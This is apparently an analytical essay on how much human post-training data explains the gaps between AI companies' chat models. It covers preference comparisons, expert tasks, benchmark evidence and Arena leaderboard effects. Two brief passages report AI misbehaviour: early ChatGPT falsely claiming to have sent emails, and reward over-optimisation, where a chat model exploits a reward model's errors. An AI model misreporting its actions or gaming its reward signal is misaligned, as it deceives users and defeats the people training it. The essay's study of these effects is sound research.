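More recent versions of the argument rely less on volunteers and more on substitutes. Lambert writes that synthetic data has "largely won" for instruction data, because strong models now produce better answers than most human writers can at scale. Foody, despite his sales pitch, said in 2026 that any model weaker than Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, could learn from tasks that K3 creates. His company also sells ready-made datasets to several customers at once, on the grounds that ten developers shouldn't each have to build the same thing. On competition policy, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2025) questions the fear that a few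 companies will corner the market by controlling data.

On this view, a follower that gains access to the leader's model should be able to close most of the gap within a generation or two, for far less than the leader spent. The remaining gaps should be largest where the leader's outputs are hard to obtain or where followers can learn little from an answer about how the model produced it. Restricting access to outputs should slow followers more than keeping the original comparisons private.

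### The base-model view

OpenAI described its 2022 training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. People who hold the base-model view apply this idea to differences between companies. If pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's ability and post-training mainly brings it out, a company with a stronger base model will have a better chat model even if its human data is unremarkable. Supporters often cite Meta's 2023 LIMA experiment, which trained a base model on only 1,000 examples, and OpenAI's comparison, also from 2023, of GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF.

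Schulman did not hold this view, but he gave some of the best examples in its favour. Early versions of ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent emails or called taxis. He recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining its limits fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples had not mentioned. A model trained as an assistant only in English also behaved sensibly in Spanish. Training on preferences for helpfulness improved answers about science and programming even without examples from those subjects, because the base model's training data already included the manuals.

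He generalized from such cases that, with enough data, a developer can get a weak model to do almost anything, but has to put a lot of effort into each skill. A stronger model "might just do the right thing" with no extra data. If so, human data would partly make up for a weaker base model, and companies would need less of it for any given skill as their base models improved.

Foody described a limit that applies to newer training methods as well. If a model fails every attempt at a task, reinforcement learning has no success to build on. Foody's team looks for tasks that a model usually fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16. The chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is

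1 − (1 − p)^16

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If p is 5%, the result is 56%, and the model has a good chance of learning something. If p is 0.1%, it is under 2%, and most of the computing time produces no useful signal. The same expert-written task can therefore be valuable to a company with a strong base model and nearly worthless to one with a weak model.

Contrary Research's profile *Surge AI* cites a broader argument for putting computing power first, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that raw computing power is worth more than human expertise. This suggests that paying experts to label huge amounts of training data is a poor investment. The profile responds that human data work has changed at each stage of the industry but has never disappeared. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) emphasises that computing resources, data and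 talent are all key inputs, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with a company's lead.

Recent evidence partly supports both sides. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attribute 18 months of its progress to post-training alone. If they are right, pretraining cannot explain those gains. But much of that post-training was reinforcement learning on a large and growing amount of compute, so the view's emphasis on compute and algorithms still holds. They also report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining efforts.

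The Google memo also fits this view about as well as it fits the head-start view. Volunteers built passable chat models within weeks of getting LLaMA, but had not managed to before. They seem to have been missing the base model, which Meta had paid for.

The base-model view predicts that the ranking of chat models will follow pretraining and compute. If two leading companies swapped their preference data, their models would change in style but keep roughly the same abilities. A company with a strong new base model should need only a modest human-data programme to catch up.

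### The moved-advantage view

According to Foody, the market for human data changed around 2024. Vendors used to recruit large crowds to write answers and choose between pairs of them. Now they recruit software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers to design difficult tasks and write rubrics for them. He said Mercor's experts had worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026.

Foody argues that this work stays scarce because a model cannot reliably grade its own output at the limit of its ability. A model that has made a poor slide deck, for example, will often miss what is wrong with it. Mathematics is an exception, because software can check the answer. Foody said that if Anthropic asked its model Fable to write the grading criteria for tasks that Fable fails, half the criteria might be wrong, which would be too much noise for training to work. Someone who knows more than the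 model therefore has to write the criteria, and fewer people qualify as models improve.

Kourabi and Patel also point to differences in supply. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but nobody has assembled an equivalent collection of reinforcement learning tasks, and people still have to build most of them from scratch. Many vendors, by contrast, can supply comparisons of everyday answers, and many models can imitate them.

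The two vendors disagree somewhat about how far the change has gone. Foody describes a transition away from crowd work. According to the notes on Chen's interview, written answers, comparisons, rubrics and RL environments came in sequence, each adding to the earlier methods without replacing them. Surge still sells all of them, though Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of whether agents can do a professional accountant's work, suggests that its attention has shifted toward professional work. Foody's company came later and grew with expert work, so he has more reason to say the older business is over.

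It is also uncertain whether the new data will give anyone a lasting advantage, because rivals could buy it, copy the behaviour it produces or build something similar. Prime Intellect, the company behind Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, runs a shared hub for environments and wants to open this kind of training to everyone. Someone could therefore accept that the advantage has moved and still expect it to be brief.

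If this view is right, companies will spend less of their data budgets on comparisons of ordinary answers and more on expert tasks, which they will guard more closely. A company should lead in the occupations for which it has bought or built the most tasks, and a large archive of old comparisons should help it little there.

### When data protects a company

Economists have studied similar questions for other products. Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020, later published in the RAND Journal of Economics) models a company that improves its product with data from its customers. The better product may attract more customers, who provide more data.

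The model has an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price, period after period. In each period, the value of a company's product to a customer is

s + f(min(N, N*))

Here s is the product's value without any learning from customers, N is the number of periods in which the company has already served the market, and f converts the accumulated data into extra value. After N* periods, more data stops helping. All customers take the better offer, so only the company that wins a period learns from it, which makes it easier for that company to win again.

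An entrant can overcome the incumbent's data advantage if it has more to gain from learning. Suppose both products are worth 10 without data. The incumbent has learned all it can, and its product is worth 14. The entrant's product would be worth 10 in the first period, 13 in the second and 16 from then on. Compared with staying, switching to the entrant would lose 4 in the first period and 1 in the second, then gain 2 in every later period.

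Hagiu and Wright show that in this version of the model, price competition leads to the outcome that creates the most total value. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, switching to the entrant is worth about 11 in total, and the entrant wins by selling below cost until its product catches up. If each period counts for only 50% as much, the total is −3.5 and the incumbent keeps the market. A patient rival with a better algorithm can therefore beat a company that has more data.

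In the model, data is a by-product of serving customers. The model therefore fits data from customer use better than it fits commissioned comparisons, which a rival can obtain without winning any customers.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning *across users*, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning *within a user*, in which it improves the product only for that customer. Comparisons that train a shared model are learning across users. A chat model that remembers one person's projects learns within a user, which makes that person less likely to leave but does not attract new customers. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, which could become harder for a business to leave as it adapts to the staff who use it.

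In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), a guide for executives, Hagiu and Wright warn that people usually "grossly overestimate" the advantage data gives. Their article *Is knowledge power?* explains why and sets out conditions for a strong position, which can be restated as five questions.

**Does the data add much to the product?** On the base-model view, comparison data gives the maker of a chat model little advantage. Data on viewing habits similarly gives a television maker little advantage, because people choose a television for its picture and size.

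**Does more data keep helping?** More data adds little once a product has learned a simple task. A smart thermostat soon learns when its owner wants the heating on, and Nest, which was first to market, now has strong competitors. More data can stay valuable for longer when rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data and need far more to reach 99.99%, but that last improvement is worth the most because lives depend on it. If customers pay a chat model's developer mainly for reliability in difficult legal or medical work, more data may keep adding value long after the average score has levelled off.

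**Does the data stay relevant?** If preference data ages quickly, the leader cannot rely on the data it already has, and a steady supply of new data matters more than a large archive. *Time and the Value of Data* (2022) reaches the same conclusion and finds that adding old data can even make a model less accurate.

**Can rivals imitate the result?** If competitors can see an improvement in a product, they can copy it without the data that led to it. A chat model's improvements are visible in its answers, though an answer may not reveal how to produce others like it.

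Rivals may be able to buy the data, use public collections or find another source. In slides from 2024, Hagiu argues that large public datasets and open models make a position based on data harder to defend, and that truly unique customer data is rare.

Data gives a company a lasting advantage only if the answers to all five questions are favourable, because a rival needs just one effective way to overcome that advantage. The lasting-advantage view therefore has the most to establish. The table shows how the four views differ on these questions for chat models.

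| Question about chat models | Where the views part |
|---|---|
| How much of the gap between models came from post-training data? | The base-model view expects a small share. The other three expect a large one, at least for a time. |
| Do more human comparisons keep improving a model? | The lasting-advantage view needs gains to continue. The moved-advantage view expects them to flatten for comparisons but not for expert tasks. |
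| How quickly do comparisons age? | Fast ageing favours the head-start view, unless the leader can also collect fresh data faster than its rivals. |
| Can a rival learn what it needs from the leader's outputs? | The head-start view expects it to catch up most of the way. The lasting-advantage view expects important gaps to remain. |
| Can AI judges and written principles replace people? | The head-start view expects them to. The moved-advantage view agrees for ordinary answers but not for work at the limit of a model's ability. |
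| Can rivals buy the same data? | Shared vendors favour the head-start view. Exclusive contracts favour the lasting-advantage view. |
| Do users supply data that others cannot get? | If they do, the lasting-advantage view holds for companies with popular products, even if purchased comparisons are easy to match. |
| Are expert-written tasks now the scarce data? | The moved-advantage view depends on this. The base-model view expects their value to be limited by the model that attempts them. |

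The conditions fit stored data better than they fit the skill that Schulman described. A company can keep its comparisons private, but it cannot stop the people who know how to use them from taking another job. Sernau thought Google was already sharing its secrets with OpenAI through a "steady flow of poached senior researchers". Tacit knowledge can leave with a few people, but organisational knowledge depends on many people who have learned to work together, so a rival that hires a few of them gets only part of it.

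## How much of the gap between models came from post-training data

One chat model can be better than another because people prefer its answers or because it can do work that the other cannot, such as solving a harder mathematics problem. Evidence up to 2024 suggests that post-training accounts for a large share of the gap in preference and a smaller, disputed share of the gap in ability. The effect of the data alone is hard to separate, because a company that improves a model after pretraining usually changes the data, the method and the computing power together.

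### Which answers people prefer

In an early comparison, OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when OpenAI put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, so some of the gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted.

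Ratings put such percentages on a common scale. The best-known ones come from Chatbot Arena, or Arena for short, a public website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. If model A is rated D points above model B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling in different units, with 100 points equal to a difference of about 0.58 in reward score. InstructGPT's 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, and its 71% win rate to about 155. Prompting alone therefore closed nearly half the gap, if a single scale can describe the contractors' preferences.

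The 100-point figure comes from Schulman's 2024 interview with Patel, who noted that the current GPT-4 was rated about 100 points above the original release. That gap corresponds to a 64% win rate, so users would still choose the older model about one time in three. Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training. He mentioned the quality and quantity of data, repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting more data, and changes in the kind of annotation. He was in a good position to know, but his list mixes data with method. The base model had also changed, because OpenAI had extended its knowledge from September 2021 well into 2023.

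### What the model can do

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of exams including the LSAT, the SAT and many Advanced Placement tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams rose or fell by several points, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's ability.

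However, the test used only multiple-choice questions, which a base model can answer by continuing the exam paper with a single letter. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other free answers, because its method of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions. The report also describes a large gain from RLHF on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The exam result therefore shows that RLHF added little knowledge of school and university subjects, but it does not show how much RLHF helped with longer work.

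In *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Meta researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote the rest. People rated the model's answers to 300 test prompts as equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 43% against GPT-4.

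Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format and style to use with people. Their evidence does not fully support this. The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of cases. A test of general prompts is also weak evidence about whether tuning can improve a model's performance on difficult mathematics or code.

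Two later tests reached different conclusions because they looked at different things. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared each word in answers from Llama 2's chat version with what the base model would have written next. The base model's top prediction was the same word about 78% of the time. Many of the differences were stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and warnings. That fits the hypothesis, although changing a single word in a calculation can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

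*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested models directly on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added examples, roughly following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data removes a similar fraction of the remaining error. Style levelled off after a small number of examples, but reasoning kept improving. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and so had an interest in this result. One would also expect this result if LIMA's 1,000 examples had mostly taught a format.

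A version of the original idea is still common. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

### Same base model, different data

The most useful evidence comes from groups that started with the same base model. In 2024, Meta released the Llama 3.1 base models along with its own "Instruct" versions, trained with private human comparisons. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, then trained the same base models on data it made public, and *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

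Ai2 trained its models on about 940,000 instruction examples, then on comparisons (roughly 270,000 for the smaller model), and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It used GPT-4o to judge the comparisons, so a model from Meta's rival OpenAI mostly replaced Meta's annotators. The table gives some of Ai2's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, in per cent.

| Test | Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | After preference training | Final Tülu 3 | Meta's Instruct |
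|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 scores | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judges which answer is better) | 12 | 34 | 35 | 24 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| Safety tests | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

Ai2's smaller model finished 2.6 points ahead of Meta's on average, and its 70-billion-parameter model led by the same margin, 76.0 to 73.4. Much of the lead came from safety and AlpacaEval, and without those two tests the smaller model's lead shrinks to about one point. Ai2 also chose the tests and used several of them while developing the model, so it would be fairer to call the Ai2 and Meta models about equal in ability than to say that Ai2 won.

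Even a draw is some evidence against the idea that Meta's private comparisons gave it an advantage. Lambert estimates that Meta had spent at least $10 million on them, and a much smaller team at Ai2 matched the outcome within months. But Ai2 relied on GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have done this if no developer had paid for human data first.

The middle columns show the effect of training on preference comparisons, with the base model and instruction data held fixed. The AlpacaEval score almost tripled, and the school mathematics score rose by eight points. Knowledge rose by about three points, while coding and safety fell. Preference training therefore affected more than style, but its largest effect by far was on AlpacaEval, which measures preference.

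NVIDIA got a more lopsided result when it trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Instruct model further, using a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, the public set of about 10,000 human comparisons. In Ai2's tests, the resulting Nemotron model scored 66% on AlpacaEval, double Meta's 33%, but its average over all the tests was 65.5, about eight points below the model it started from. Some of that loss may reflect automatic graders that failed to score its longer, more heavily formatted answers correctly. Either way, a small public dataset was enough to produce a large lead in preference without a similar lead in ability.

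In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of instruction data more strictly than Ai2 had. They kept the base model and training settings the same and changed only the dataset, comparing Ai2's Tülu collection, SmolTalk and the older Orca collection. More than a third of the Tülu examples were about mathematics, and 95% were single exchanges. In SmolTalk, 70% of the examples had more than one exchange.

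Across 14 tests, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B base model averaged 41.7. Tuning raised the average to 47.7 with Orca, 50.3 with Tülu and 51.4 with SmolTalk. Even the weakest of the three datasets added six points, and using the best one added another 3.7. The spread was wider in coding, where HumanEval scores ran from 51% with Orca to 59% with Tülu.

The researchers then combined the best-rated parts of Tülu and SmolTalk. The resulting dataset was 14% smaller than Tülu and matched or exceeded both sources on key tests. Careful selection can therefore remove a one-point gap between good datasets. But the experiment included no preference training and used only public data, so it cannot show how much better a leading company's private collection might be.

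### Unchanged base models at OpenAI and Anthropic

The open experiments used small models. For the leading companies, the strongest claim is Kourabi and Patel's that GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. This is an analyst firm's belief, and OpenAI has not published which base models it used. In November 2026, however, OpenAI released figures that allow a partial check of the claim.

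The figures are *pretraining losses*. To calculate one, a developer shows a base model text it has not seen, takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token, and averages the results. A lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses on a sample of its own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds something close to the base-model view. He wrote that the many other techniques are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

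Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these values:

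| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.876 means just under 42%.

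GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as they would if they shared a base model, and o3's is very close. This supports Kourabi and Patel but doesn't prove them right, because two different bases could happen to have the same loss. Their claim about GPT-5 is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He also reports a concern that the flat stretch is an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI's sample of code was small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

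Whichever base model o3 was built on, its 22-point gain over GPT-4o is hard to attribute to pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower. These comparisons contradict the simplest form of the base-model view, in which the company with the stronger base always has the stronger model.

The index figures are much weaker evidence that *human preference data* in particular caused the gains. The main change between GPT-4o and o3 was large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Claude followed a similar pattern, with its index score rising by 2.9 points from version 3.5 to 3.6 and by 7.6 points with 3.7, the version in which Anthropic introduced extended reasoning.

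nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested in late 2026 that the same change explains who led and when. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of its first reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, after which it caught up. If both speed-ups came from scaling reinforcement learning, much of the gap between the two companies was a difference in timing. This is one reading of sparse data, and the blogger offered it against the more popular explanation that AI coding agents had accelerated Anthropic's research.

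#### An estimate from open models

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried in November 2026 to put a number on gains from outside pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base on text newer than the models' training data, and fitted

capability index = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

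The last term measures improvement over time among models built on equally good base models. It was 6.9 index points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

The best available estimate is probably that post-training contributed about half of the recent progress in open models. That half can't all be attributed to data, because the date term also includes better algorithms, more computing power for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when the model answers, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to closed models.

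The split between pretraining and post-training also changes over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss of Anthropic's best released model fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 by late 2026, according to 机器之心. Pretraining explains little of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 but may explain much of the progress in 2026 models.

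#### Whether "algorithmic progress" includes data

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he used this to explain why most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, needed fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This seems at first to favour the base-model view, which credits algorithms over data.

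However, he was comparing algorithms with the amount of computing power in a training run, not with data. Neither the Chinese nor the English account of his post includes a definition that settles whether data counts as part of algorithms. In common usage it often does. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, and notes that people often call the resulting savings in computing power algorithmic progress.

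Better data can account for most of the progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of yearly model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44 times, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han studied pretraining text, which has little to do with human comparisons, and their training runs were far smaller than a leading company's. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat Kaplan's remark as evidence that data mattered little.

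### Whether chat rankings measure the advantage or reward it

Many claims about who leads in post-training rest on Arena ratings. In 2024 Interconnects linked Arena gains to better post-training and described them as largely gains in style and robustness. If Arena's voters are a fair sample of users, Arena is therefore a good measure of what preference data is meant to improve. But a company can also raise its rating by learning what Arena's voters in particular like.

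Arena voters respond partly to an answer's length and formatting. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Arena's operators, added terms for the difference in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula that predicts votes. A model's adjusted rating estimates how it would do against an answer of similar appearance. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. The method cannot fully separate style from substance, because a longer answer sometimes contains more of what the user wanted.

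*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised the more serious problem that companies did not have equal access to the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. The study examined about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025 and found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4.

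Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even when nothing has improved. If 27 equally good versions are each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means only a 53% win rate, but it can move a model several places where the leaders are close together. Fresh votes after release should remove most of this error, but not the benefit of having learned which version voters like best.

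Access to the votes was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of equal size, in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from the site, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but scores on MMLU did not improve.

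This is one of the few direct experiments on the value of data from real users, and it held the base model, training method and amount of data constant. Performance more than doubled, but only on the kind of question the site's visitors ask. A company with a lot of this data could therefore appear far ahead on Arena without doing any better on an exam.

Arena's operators disputed much of the paper. They replied that private testing was open to every developer, that it helped companies find the version people liked, and that companies that submitted fewer models had not been treated unfairly. They also objected to some of the counts. On the training experiment, they pointed out that a language model, rather than human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers. That objection is fair, and the headline figure may not hold for Arena's own ratings. It does less to answer the point about access,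 because developers with more data from the site could still study its questions and tune for them.

The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how much tuning for Arena could raise a model's rating. Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. That rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had optimised for conversation and which wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. When Arena added the different version that developers could download, it ranked about 32nd, more than 100 points lower.

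Arena's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They published over 2,000 of the contests and changed the rules. The two versions had the same model name and presumably the same base model, so post-training alone accounted for a difference of some 30 places. Few people who read the winning answers afterwards thought the higher-ranked version was more capable.

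A high Arena rating is good evidence that a company knows how to please Arena's voters, and preference data from similar users is the most direct way to learn that. Using the rating to prove that preference data makes better models is therefore partly circular. Ratings adjusted for style, and tests with checkable answers, are better evidence of an advantage that would hold with a different audience.

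### An experiment that would divide the credit

Even with perfect measurements, no single percentage could describe the share of the gap due to post-training data, because the data's value depends on the base model. Djuhera and colleagues' scores can illustrate this, since they tuned a second, weaker base model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the same datasets.

| Base model | Untuned | Tuned on Tülu data |
|---|---|---|
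| SmolLM2-1.7B | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 50.3 |

The gap between the untuned small model and the tuned large one is 19.2 points. Tuning on the same data added 4.0 points to the small model and 8.6 to the large one, so the share attributed to the data depends on the order of the changes. The data accounts for 21% of the gap if the small model is tuned before being replaced with the large one, and 45% if the replacement comes first. Averaging the two orders, a convention called the Shapley value, gives about a third.

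To explain the gap between two leading companies' models, researchers would need to test all eight combinations of the companies' base models, post-training data and training methods. Two of those combinations are the companies' own products. If models built on company A's base performed better whatever data they received, the base-model view would be right about that pair. If A's data improved both bases by similar amounts, the data itself would deserve credit. If A's data helped only when A's own team trained the model, the advantage would come mostly from the team's skill.

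Preference comparisons complicate the exchange, because A's would be off-policy for B's base model, meaning that they judge answers another model wrote. The researchers would need a second arm in which each company's annotators, following their usual instructions, judge new answers from the other company's model. If only the new comparisons produced a gain, the value would lie in how the company collects comparisons rather than in those it already has.

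They would also need two sets of results. One would be from people comparing answers to new prompts without knowing which model wrote them, with the results adjusted for length and layout. The other would be from difficult tasks that neither company had trained on. They would have to run each combination more than once, because results from good open datasets differ by only a few points, and chance variation could easily hide those differences.

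Rivals are unlikely to share their preference data, but any one company could run a smaller test on its own. It could train separate copies of the same base model with the same method, one on its own human comparisons, one on public comparisons and one on an equal number of comparisons judged by a model. None of the leading developers has published such a test for a current model.

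## Whether more human comparisons keep helping, and how quickly they age

A private stock of comparisons protects its owner only if a rival with fewer gets noticeably worse results and comparisons made for past models help to train the next one. In experiments, gains fairly consistently continue into the hundreds of thousands of comparisons but shrink quickly. There is much less evidence on how quickly comparisons age, and most of it is indirect.

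### How much a larger collection adds

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on its growing collection of Llama 2 comparisons as each weekly batch arrived. *Llama 2* reports that accuracy rose with more data and with larger models, and had not levelled off with the data Meta had. Meta concluded that more annotation would help further. It also assumed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model.

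One complication is *over-optimisation*, in which a chat model exploits the reward model's errors. At first the answers improve along with their scores, but if training goes on long enough, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a simulated judge because human judgements would have cost too much. The judge, a reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the original judge.

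One way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a chat model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The improvement in true quality followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it grows as the chosen answers move away from the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors slow and then reverse that rise. Quality peaks at d = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak gain is 1.0, and the developer reaches it by picking from about 150 answers. If better data lowered β to 0.2, the peak gain would rise to 1.25, and the developer could pick from about 1,400 answers before quality began to fall.

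Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation, although they could not find a simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once added nothing. In this setup, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, so it was no substitute for more data.

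Developers cannot avoid the problem by training directly on comparisons, as direct preference optimisation does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also over-optimise, and that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning with a reward model fits their results too.

A formula for the effect of data came four years after Gao and colleagues' study, from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from a simple limit. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, even the best of a very large number is only a few standard deviations above average. The possible gain is therefore at most

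σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With few comparisons, the data sets the limit, and optimising harder risks over-optimisation. With many, K sets the limit, and the developer can afford to optimise harder.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a larger reward model as the judge. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, though for the smallest reward models the logarithm of M itself fit about equally well. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse 33.6% of the labels.

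On either curve, a company with 30,000 comparisons would get about two-thirds of the improvement that a company with 300,000 would get, measured against a reward model trained on 600. The last third would require another 270,000 comparisons. The leader's extra data helps, but a tenfold lead in data produces far less than a tenfold lead in quality. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human judges, or by training a chat model instead of picking from its answers.

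### What the extra comparisons improve

A better reward model does not always produce a better chat model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models, mostly on reasoning tasks. They improved a reward model for mathematics by adding either new questions or more solutions to the same questions. For training sets of the same size, new questions helped more.

The chat model gained less from additional data. The researchers collected over 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, but scores on mathematics and coding rose early and then nearly levelled off, even as the reward model's scores kept climbing. With the same reward model, the average gain from RLHF also fell from 4.4% for a chat model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that larger models gained less. Reinforcement learning with verifiable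 rewards has since produced much larger gains in reasoning, so the plateau probably reflects the limits of learned reward models more than those of reinforcement learning in general.

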